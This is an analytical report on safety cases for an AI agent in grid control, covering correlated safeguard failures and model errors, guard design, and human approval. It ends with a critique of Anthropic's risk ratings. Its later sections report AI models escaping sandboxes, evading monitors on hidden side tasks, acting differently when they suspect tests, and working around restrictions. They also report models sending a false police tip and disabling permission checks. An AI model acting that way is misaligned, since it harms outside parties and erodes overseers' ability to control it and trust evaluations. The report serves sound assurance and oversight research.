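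Developers often call checks on a model "guardrails". The announcement of a white paper, University of York's *New white paper* (2024), questions whether this idea is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. The criticism is fair, because engineers design a roadside guardrail for vehicles of a certain weight and speed at a place where they are likely to leave the road. An assessor can do little with the statement that an agent "has guardrails" until the operator specifies which harm each one prevents, how often it fails to, how often it blocks something useful and what happens then.

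### Do layers of protection multiply?

Operators can add more safeguards and hope that one catches what another misses. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the interim report for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul highlights this "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer has holes but in different places. How much the extra layers help depends on how little their holes overlap.

Suppose each of two safeguards misses one dangerous order in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss one in 10,000. But if all the misses fall in the hardest tenth of dangerous orders, and each safeguard misses a tenth of those independently of the other, both miss 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 1,000. If both miss exactly the same orders, the second safeguard adds nothing, and the pair still misses one in 100.

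Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap:

share missed by both = p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. In the example with the hardest tenth, ρ is only 0.09, but the joint miss rate is ten times what it would be if the misses were independent. A small correlation matters more when misses are rarer, because p₁ · p₂ shrinks much faster than the other term.

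*Common-cause failure* occurs when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. If the agent, the guard and the operator's screen all depend on the same voltage sensors, a fault in those sensors can make all three fail. Adding a fourth layer that uses the same sensors won't help.

Separate teams can also make the same mistake without sharing anything so obvious. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran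 all 27 on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were good; six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs written at different universities also shared faults. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers.

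The experiment covered one fairly small program, mostly written by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that using several versions is useless. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point out that the average benefit was considerable. But an assessor can't multiply the versions' failure rates to work out how often they would all fail together.

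In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 initial tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometrical error, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs by models from several companies.

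Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one program makes, but it is much less effective against mistakes that many programs share.

Butler and Finelli (1991) argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at very low failure rates, an operator cannot in practice show by testing that two safeguards are independent. In their example, two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, they fail together once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and the engineers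 might take that as proof of independence.

Showing that programs fail independently would require measuring their joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system without looking inside it. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can show that programs are not independent, but can never establish independence at the failure rates required for aircraft.

Their argument is less discouraging for moderate claims. The grid operator needs its combined safeguards to miss no more than one dangerous command in 1,000. It can test this without assuming that the safeguards fail independently, by running 3,000 dangerous commands through the whole system and counting how many get past every safeguard.

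### How often language models make the same mistakes

The obvious way to check a model's free-text output is with a second language model, preferably from another company, but recent measurements suggest that the second model would share many of the first one's errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the comparison of more than 350 models that Tan cites. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A better guard model's remaining mistakes may therefore be more like the agent's.

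*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later reported an even higher figure. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel of model judges provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by a rule of thumb that survey statisticians use for related tests, the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.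 When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that would be expected of independent judges.

These items were often ambiguous, and an answer counted as "wrong" if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The models may therefore do better on questions with clear answers. But advice in a grid emergency could be ambiguous too, and an operator who saw nine models agree would probably feel much more than 91% sure.

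Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They gave 15 open models true and false claims, and used each model's internal activations to determine whether it classified a claim as true. Pairing across families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

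Diversity might matter more when the guards are more accurate. If two guards each missed only 1% of dangerous advice, the same fall in correlation would reduce their joint misses from about one in 270 to one in 370. Independent guards would both miss only one in 10,000, so even the more diverse pair would let through 27 times as much dangerous advice. This assumes that the correlation stays the same as errors become rarer, which nobody has shown.

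Correlations between pairs can also hide the risk that every layer fails at once. If three safeguards each miss half of all cases, every pair can be independent whether all three miss together in a quarter of cases or never. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. The 5.2% figure rests on just 17 problems, and the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, no vote or other way of choosing among the models' answers could have got those problems right.

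Operators can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they share an error. The grid operator could ask its agent and its guard whether a line is overloaded, and separately whether it is within its limit. Counting these shared contradictions gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, because the test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

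People may make more varied mistakes than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three well-known models, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasting is very different from grid control, but the difference in correlation is a reason to use a person, or a quite different kind of program, as the next layer.

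### Pairing a complex model with a simple guard

Disagreement between two channels is useful when there is a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. But if both programs are complex, a case that makes one fail is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely than usual to fail too.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way round this for a complex channel paired with a very simple one. They had in mind systems like the one at Sizewell B, where about 100,000 lines of software could shut down the reactor and a much simpler hard-wired system could do so too. Instead of estimating how often the simple channel fails, they ask how likely it is to contain any dangerous fault at all. If it contains none, it is "perfect"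 and will never fail dangerously, however hard the case. Then

chance that both fail ≤ pA × pB

where pA is the chance that the complex channel fails on a demand, and pB is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

The argument first assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The system can then fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel has a fault is settled before the demand arrives, so a hard case that makes the complex channel more likely to fail cannot put a fault into the simple one. The probability that the complex channel fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect, even though the two channels' failure rates could not be multiplied.

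Both channels could still share a mistake in their requirements or sensors. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of such a common cause, which makes the bound approximately C + pA × pB. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the lowest value that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause faults.

For the grid agent's emergency limit, that would leave 4×10⁻⁵ for the product.

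| Chance that the agent sends a dangerous command in an emergency | Clean simulated emergencies needed | Highest acceptable probability that the guard is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 40% |

The middle row looks achievable for a guard that enforces a narrow rule. If the guard only has to stop the agent from earthing a live line, engineers could write it in a few lines of code, prove the code correct and test it heavily. After that, 96% confidence that it has no dangerous fault seems reasonable. A guard that has to predict the voltages across a whole grid is much harder to call perfect, because its equations may leave out an important effect.

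The value of C also needs its own argument. If the agent and the guard use the same sensors, and the sensors give misleading readings in one emergency in 10,000, C is at least 10⁻⁴, twice the entire limit. Burns and Littlewood describe a similar weakness in control systems whose two channels must meet the same deadlines. If the engineers set a deadline too late for safety, both channels can meet it and the system still fails.

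An assessor's doubts about the agent and the guard can be linked even when their failures are independent. If the agent fails in a way that suggests its designers misunderstood the grid, the assessor should also doubt the guard's requirements. The product bound does not by itself make these beliefs independent, so Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address the problem in a later paper, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

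A simple channel could also cover some failures to act. If the agent has not stopped a fall in voltage after a set time, an automatic scheme could disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid. But disconnecting customers tends to raise voltages, so it would make an overvoltage worse. The scheme therefore has to detect which kind of emergency is occurring, and each additional kind makes it more complex and a claim of perfection less believable.

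### Human approval as a safeguard

Many operators would prefer a person to approve each important action. Conventional code can guarantee that the agent asks for approval, as it did in every run of the Greek control-room prototype. But those runs provide no evidence of how often a tired or hurried operator would refuse a bad order.

People tend to rely too much on aids that are usually right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that occasionally made mistakes. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events the aid did not point out, and some followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

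If the grid agent proposed a dangerous order in one of every 100 emergencies, an operator with two emergencies a year would see such an order about once every 50 years. Most staff would spend their careers approving good orders, and would get less practice at refusing bad ones as the agent improved.

Emergencies also leave little time for review. If the agent proposes 20 orders in ten minutes, staff have 30 seconds for each. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they had misread the state of the reactor. They were trained and had no AI to defer to, so adding a person to the loop doesn't guarantee a correct decision.

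Staff may also approve a bad order for the same reason the agent gave it. If they read only the agent's summary of the alarms, they will probably believe the same false story. They would be a more independent check if they saw the raw measurements, and better still if they formed their own view before seeing the agent's proposal, though that takes time too.

The operator can test its staff as it would test a judge, by planting 29 dangerous orders in realistic drills. If the staff catch all 29, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten under those conditions. A much stronger claim would take hundreds of drills, and staff who know they are in a drill may be unusually alert. The operator would find it hard to justify assuming that human approval reduces the share of dangerous orders carried out in an emergency by more than a factor of ten.

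For known kinds of emergency, staff could do most of their checking in advance. Engineers could take days instead of seconds to consider each response, and conventional code could restrict the agent to choosing among those they approved. In an emergency that nobody had planned for, the agent would have to either choose a response designed for a different emergency or wait for a person to judge a new one in the few minutes available.

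## How is the evidence joined into a case, and who should accept it?

A grid operator could have thousands of simulated emergencies, a proof about a guard, drill records and a training log. Someone still has to explain why this evidence shows that the agent meets its limit of one catastrophic error in 20,000 emergencies. A safety case is that explanation in writing.

A *claim* is a statement that must be true for the system to be safe enough, such as "The guard blocks any command that would earth a live line." *Evidence* is something an outsider can inspect, such as the proof of the guard's code. The *argument* is the reason the evidence supports the claim. In this example, the argument might be that the proof covers every possible command and that commands can reach the switches only through the guard.

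A *defeater* is a reason why a step in the argument might fail. Suppose the claim is that the agent seldom sends dangerous commands, and the evidence is 3,000 simulated emergencies without one. If the agent then sent several in a run of real emergencies, that would contradict the claim. If the judge had overlooked dangerous commands in the simulations, the evidence would be unreliable. If the agent had recognised that it was in a simulator, the records would still be accurate and the claim might be true, but the records would no longer be a good reason to believe it. An assessor who checks claims and evidence separately will miss this third problem.

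The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Other industries followed after their own disasters, most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Regulators set goals and left companies to show how they met them, because detailed rules go out of date in fast-changing industries. That reasoning suits AI well, but Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works. They also acknowledge that safety cases can become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after Britain lost a military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

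### A short case for the grid agent

The top claim is that in one named control room, with one fixed version of the model, the agent causes a catastrophic error in at most one emergency in 20,000. It needs at least seven supporting claims.

| Claim | Support | Status | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list covers every way the agent could cause a catastrophe | Analysis by engineers, control-room staff and outsiders | Argued | A new cause, like the overvoltage of 2025 |
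| The agent sends a dangerous command in at most one simulated emergency in 1,000 | 3,000 simulated emergencies without one | Measured, at 95% confidence | Dangerous commands that the judge missed |
| The agent does no worse in real emergencies | Replayed recordings, experiments that vary its suspicion of a test | Partly measured, mostly argued | A clue that appears only in real emergencies |
| The guard has no dangerous fault | Proof of its code, heavy testing | Argued, with 96% confidence | An effect missing from its equations |
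| A shared cause defeats both agent and guard at most once in 100,000 emergencies | Separate sensors | Assumed | A fault that corrupts both sets of measurements |
| Staff are no worse off when the agent does nothing or gives bad advice | A few dozen drills | Assumed | Staff who have come to rely on the agent |
| The installed system is the one that passed the tests | Version records, the same starting state in every emergency | Measured | An unannounced update by the supplier |

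The figures for the agent, the guard and shared causes combine through Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a complex channel with a simple backup:

10⁻⁵ + 0.001 × 0.04 = 5×10⁻⁵

This is the whole emergency allowance, so nothing remains for emergencies in which the agent fails to act or misleads the staff. The operator could double the simulated emergencies to 6,000. If the agent failed in none of them, the total would fall to 3×10⁻⁵, leaving 2×10⁻⁵ for everything else. But the operator would need about 150,000 failure-free drills with real staff to show that inaction and bad advice stay within that remainder, so this will remain an assumption. The operator could avoid this assumption by having staff handle every emergency as if the agent were not there, but then there would be little reason to have the agent.

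### Stating confidence without false precision

A probability for the whole case, calculated from a probability for each claim, is only as reliable as the assessor's guesses about the claims. If an assessor were 95% sure of each of the seven claims, the doubts could add up to 35%, so the assessor could be at least 65% sure that all seven hold. If the doubts were independent, the figure would be 70%.

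It is more useful to calculate what happens if a particular claim is wrong. If the agent sends a dangerous command in one real emergency in 100, instead of one in 1,000, the total rises to about 4×10⁻⁴, eight times the limit. If the guard has a fault that lets through every dangerous command, the total is about 10⁻³, or 20 times the limit. If both happen, the total is 200 times the limit. An authority can use these results to see where more work would help most, without having to estimate how likely each mistake is.

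The assessor can also state which alternatives each piece of evidence rules out. Statisticians measure this by comparing how well a claim and its rival predict the evidence:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the rival is true)]

If the agent sends a dangerous command in one of every 10,000 emergencies on average, it has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 simulated emergencies without sending one. For an agent that sends one in every 100 emergencies, the chance is about 10⁻¹³, so a clean record practically rules it out. But a clean record is almost no evidence against an agent that behaves well only in simulators, because that agent would produce the same record. The phrase "95% confident" can therefore describe how well the test distinguishes between failure rates, but it is misleading about whether the agent behaves well only in simulators.

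*Assurance 2.0* applies this kind of scrutiny to the whole case. Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped develop the method, recommend it in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). The method restricts arguments to a few standard types of step, such as dividing a claim into parts or replacing it with one that is easier to measure, and requires a justification for each step. Assessors search for defeaters and record how they resolved them. They aim for an *indefeasible* case, meaning they are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. They may add probabilities, but a high probability cannot make up for a gap in the argument.

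The grid agent's case would not meet that standard, because the assumption about staff raises a credible doubt that could change the decision. Conservative Bayesian inference would lead to the same conclusion, since a small doubt with no limit on its consequences can outweigh a very low measured failure rate.

### What the case has to include

The BIG argument, developed at the University of York, covers what belongs in a case more than how to test each step. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the technical claims to the social and ethical ones. A grounded case starts from established safety practice, such as hazard analysis.

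BIG links four arguments, which cover ethics, the whole system, any model built for a specific purpose, and any general-purpose model. For the grid agent, the system argument would contain most of the table above, and the general-purpose model argument would contain the developer's tests and training records. The ethics argument would address whose power the agent cuts when it has to disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid. The table leaves this out, and an agent could stay within its catastrophe limit while always disconnecting the same poor district.

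The methods are compatible. Assurance 2.0 would give the operator a way to challenge the claim that simulated emergencies resemble real ones, and BIG would make it harder to leave out the people affected by the agent's decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby also want to draw the system's boundaries widely, because engineers often assess only the equipment, or in AI only the algorithm, and forget the people and organisations that deliver the service.

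### Do AI developers' cases deserve the name?

Since 2024, AI developers and government researchers have written safety cases for general-purpose models, mostly about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticised this work for using the name of an established method but little of its substance. Ibrahim Habli, one of the paper's three authors, also led the work on BIG, so the criticism comes from people with a rival approach.

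Their main objection is that the AI cases are written too late. In other industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. The AI cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because its developer tested it and found no serious problem. Aircraft engineers rely on decisions made throughout development, and tests are only one part of their case. A case written at the end cannot lead anyone to design the system differently.

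The paper also identifies missing arguments. In one template from AISI researchers, the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence is enough. This would be like citing 3,000 clean runs of the grid agent without asking whether the simulator resembled a real emergency.

Some writers of such cases had acknowledged these limits in advance. Clymer and colleagues limited their 2024 framework, which many later cases follow, to deployment decisions and noted that others could adapt it to training decisions. Buhl and colleagues wrote that there was "still little clarity" about what these cases would look like. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues described the company's first full attempt as practice for possible future obligations.

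A better defence is that the developer of a general-purpose model does not know where people will use it, so it cannot list the hazards of a control room. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this makes the traditional process difficult. The developer's case is therefore incomplete, and someone who knows the control room has to finish it. But this does not excuse the late start, because the developer can still record why it chose its training data and what it did about each problem it found.

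Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a broader criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of disaster from superintelligent AI, but it presents only their own views. They reviewed the safety frameworks that five AI companies had published between 2023 and early 2025. None stated how much risk would remain after its safeguards were applied or described a process for estimating it.

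They mainly object that companies list the dangers they can foresee and treat the rest as negligible. They argue that mature industries assume they have "probably missed something important". They point out that Anthropic's framework committed the company to making a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk, yet left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not understand it well enough.

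Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers, even if these are guesses, largely so that critics can dispute them. Readers would still learn very little from an invented total for a whole case, but it is reasonable to ask for numbers for individual steps. For example, a grid operator can use the Good–Turing estimate to state the probability that the next emergency will be of a kind never seen before.

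Companies have since become more explicit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states as a separate claim that its list of threats is sufficient, and has a section on how the assessment might be wrong. But it still gives its ratings in words, not numbers, and it supports the claim about the list largely by reporting that staff searched for further threats and found none they considered important.

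### How Anthropic arrived at "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's misalignment (its pursuit of goals Anthropic did not intend) as low. One of Anthropic's tests used a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Help Net Security reported that month that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

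*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes such a test at Anthropic. A model gets a routine task that something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models. The 3.1% probably refers to this misaligned behaviour rather than to how often the model leaves its sandbox.

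The figure cannot produce a risk rating without several others:

catastrophes per year = tasks per year × share of tasks with such a temptation × 0.031 × chance that the misuse ends in catastrophe

A 3.1% misuse rate in the test is compatible with very different rates of catastrophe. Suppose the model does a billion tasks a year and one in 100,000 contains a temptation like those in the test. At that misuse rate, it would misuse outside resources about 310 times a year. If one misuse in a million ended in catastrophe, there would be a catastrophe about every 3,200 years, but if one in 1,000 did, there would be a catastrophe about every three years.

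The August *Risk Report* gives the argument for the rating, and the system card released with each new model updates that argument. The report covers eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code, escaping with a copy of its own weights and undermining decisions in major governments. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic combines its estimate of the harm with the likelihood that people will stop it.

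| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement of the danger | Anthropic's judgement of mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Present, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, and present only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Two more claims are that the eight routes cover enough of the danger and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low. The sandbox result fits best in the first row, as evidence that known misbehaviour does limited harm. It seems to have barely influenced the rating. In August, Anthropic also rated the risk from Mythos 5 as low, although the company may not yet have known that this model would misuse outside resources in 39% of scenarios.

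Much of the case also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour. If they were good at it, clean tests and monitoring that finds nothing would both be weaker evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the previous version, defends the claims about unknown misalignment by citing several converging lines of evidence. But those lines partly depend on the same claim, so they could fail together if it is wrong.

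The same system card gives an example of an update. In a test of hidden side tasks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded without detection in 22% of attempts when it did not reason first and 13.9% when it did. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, did so in 15% of attempts in both settings, against an older monitor. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at undermining its oversight and did not change the rating.

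Such an argument is more convincing for harms that take many attempts, because each attempt is another chance of detection. It is much less convincing where one act is enough, as in a grid emergency. Repeated comparisons with the previous model can also miss a gradual increase in risk. If ten updates in a row each raised the risk by 20%, and each increase seemed too small to matter, the risk would end up about six times as high. A full reassessment against a fixed limit would catch this.

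Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August because its models had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It believed its argument probably still supported "very low". Raising the rating anyway was a sensible allowance for doubt about the argument, but it also shows that the rating is a judgement rather than a result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with "low" for the new model but calls such ratings "a function of vibes", while adding that most of the resulting decisions are good.

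The 3.1% result for Mythos 5.2 is encouraging evidence that it behaves better than Mythos 5 under one kind of temptation, but it does not establish the rating. Suspicion of a test may explain part of the result, since the model suspected an alignment test in 96% of cases in UK government testing. A grid operator could not rely on the rating even if it were established, because the eight routes do not cover an agent that misreads an overvoltage by honest mistake.

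### Who should accept a case?

Anthropic built Mythos 5.2, wrote the argument, defined "low" and decided to release the model. Collman and colleagues argue that competition gives every such company a reason to understate risk. A company can do this without being dishonest, since people who have spent a year on a model may be slow to think of reasons why it is unsafe.

Outsiders have had some access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, independently reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so. The August report includes a review by Claude, which may find real mistakes but should not count as an independent assessor of its own model family.

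METR also assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. METR had ten working days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible, and ran a few tests itself, but relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR stated that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

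In ten days, assessors could run the grid agent through 60,000 simulated emergencies, but they would probably not have time to find out whether the simulator was realistic, inspect the training log and write new families of emergencies that the developer had never seen. They would also need token probabilities for the rare-event methods, records of past incidents and the right to publish their disagreements. After the UK hacking incident, Anthropic and AISI published separate assessments on the same day, which readers could compare.

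Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US aviation authority certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and approves software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. By the same logic, an authority should decide whether to accept the agent as used in the control room, not the model alone. The operator would write the case because it knows the grid. The developer would supply the claims about the model and promise not to change it without notice. An energy regulator would then decide, advised by assessors whom neither company could dismiss.

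Current law mostly covers models in general. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments for new models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but the law doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release.

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, but none was law on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which would solve much of the access problem. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

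The British government has concentrated on the assessors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, sets out plans for a code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and work on what information companies should show them. These measures could eventually help a grid regulator hire competent assessors, but they don't give anyone the power to refuse the agent.

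### How long acceptance lasts

Acceptance should last only as long as the claims supporting it remain valid. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version 69 days later. An operator that installed every version at that pace would face an average of 0.4 real emergencies per version. It would replace about two in three versions before any emergency occurred, so it would never build up a record for any version.

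Updating a model can invalidate earlier evidence, because retraining that improves the alarm summaries may also worsen the handling of an overvoltage. Anthropic acknowledged a milder form of this problem for Mythos 5.1. It described its alignment evidence as somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5 because staff had used the new model less.

Some of the grid agent's case would carry over to a new version. The proof about the guard would still hold if nobody had changed the guard or the commands it checks. The 3,000 simulated emergencies would have to be run again, which a hundred copies could do in five hours. The comparison between simulated and real emergencies would also have to be repeated, and that would take longer. Suspicion of a test may affect the new version differently from the old one, as peralice's comparison of Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests. Staff would need new drills because they would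 have learned to watch for the old version's mistakes.

The operator and the regulator could agree in advance which tests each kind of change needs, as medical regulators now allow. The agreement should also cover changes to the safeguards. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, it had also replaced the model that monitors its agents, so a comparison of detection rates reflected both the new model and the new monitor.

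Installing an update everywhere at once is a separate hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, when a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world. If 1,000 grid operators installed a new agent on the same night, they could all acquire the same fault before the next storm. Installing it in a few control rooms first would limit the damage, and the others would still have a working version.

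### What monitoring has to catch

New evidence can defeat a case even without an update. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most incidents, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

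In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline would not have shortened the delay even if the law had covered the incident, because the deadline starts only when a developer discovers what happened.

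The harm here would have been outside the company, so its own systems would have shown no damage. The grid agent could cause similar harm by sending a neighbouring control room a false account of a disturbance. Its operator would have to monitor its messages as well as its switching commands, and give the messages' recipients an easy way to report anything strange.

Monitoring also has to cover every place where the agent runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 cybersecurity test transcripts that found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed some transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while preparing material requested by METR, an outside organisation, and they contained a fourth case from January.

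Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others of similar severity. Coverage was much better, but a case that left none of those signs would not have been passed to Claude. A grid operator could measure that risk by planting known dangerous actions in its logs, as it would to test a judge.

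Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as in these incidents, and it has since added tests aimed at this behaviour. A safety case should specify in advance how an unexpected failure like this would affect it. For example, if the grid agent issued one dangerous command in a real emergency, its control of the switches might be suspended until assessors had worked out which claim in the case was wrong.

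Even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce many incidents to catch. Anthropic found through monitoring that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, or launched other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At 0.01%, a grid agent handling a million routine requests a year would do one or the other 100 times a year. Exposure also grows while a fault goes undetected. If 1,000 operators used the same agent and took two months to notice a fault, the agent would handle about 167 million routine requests and 333 emergencies in that time.
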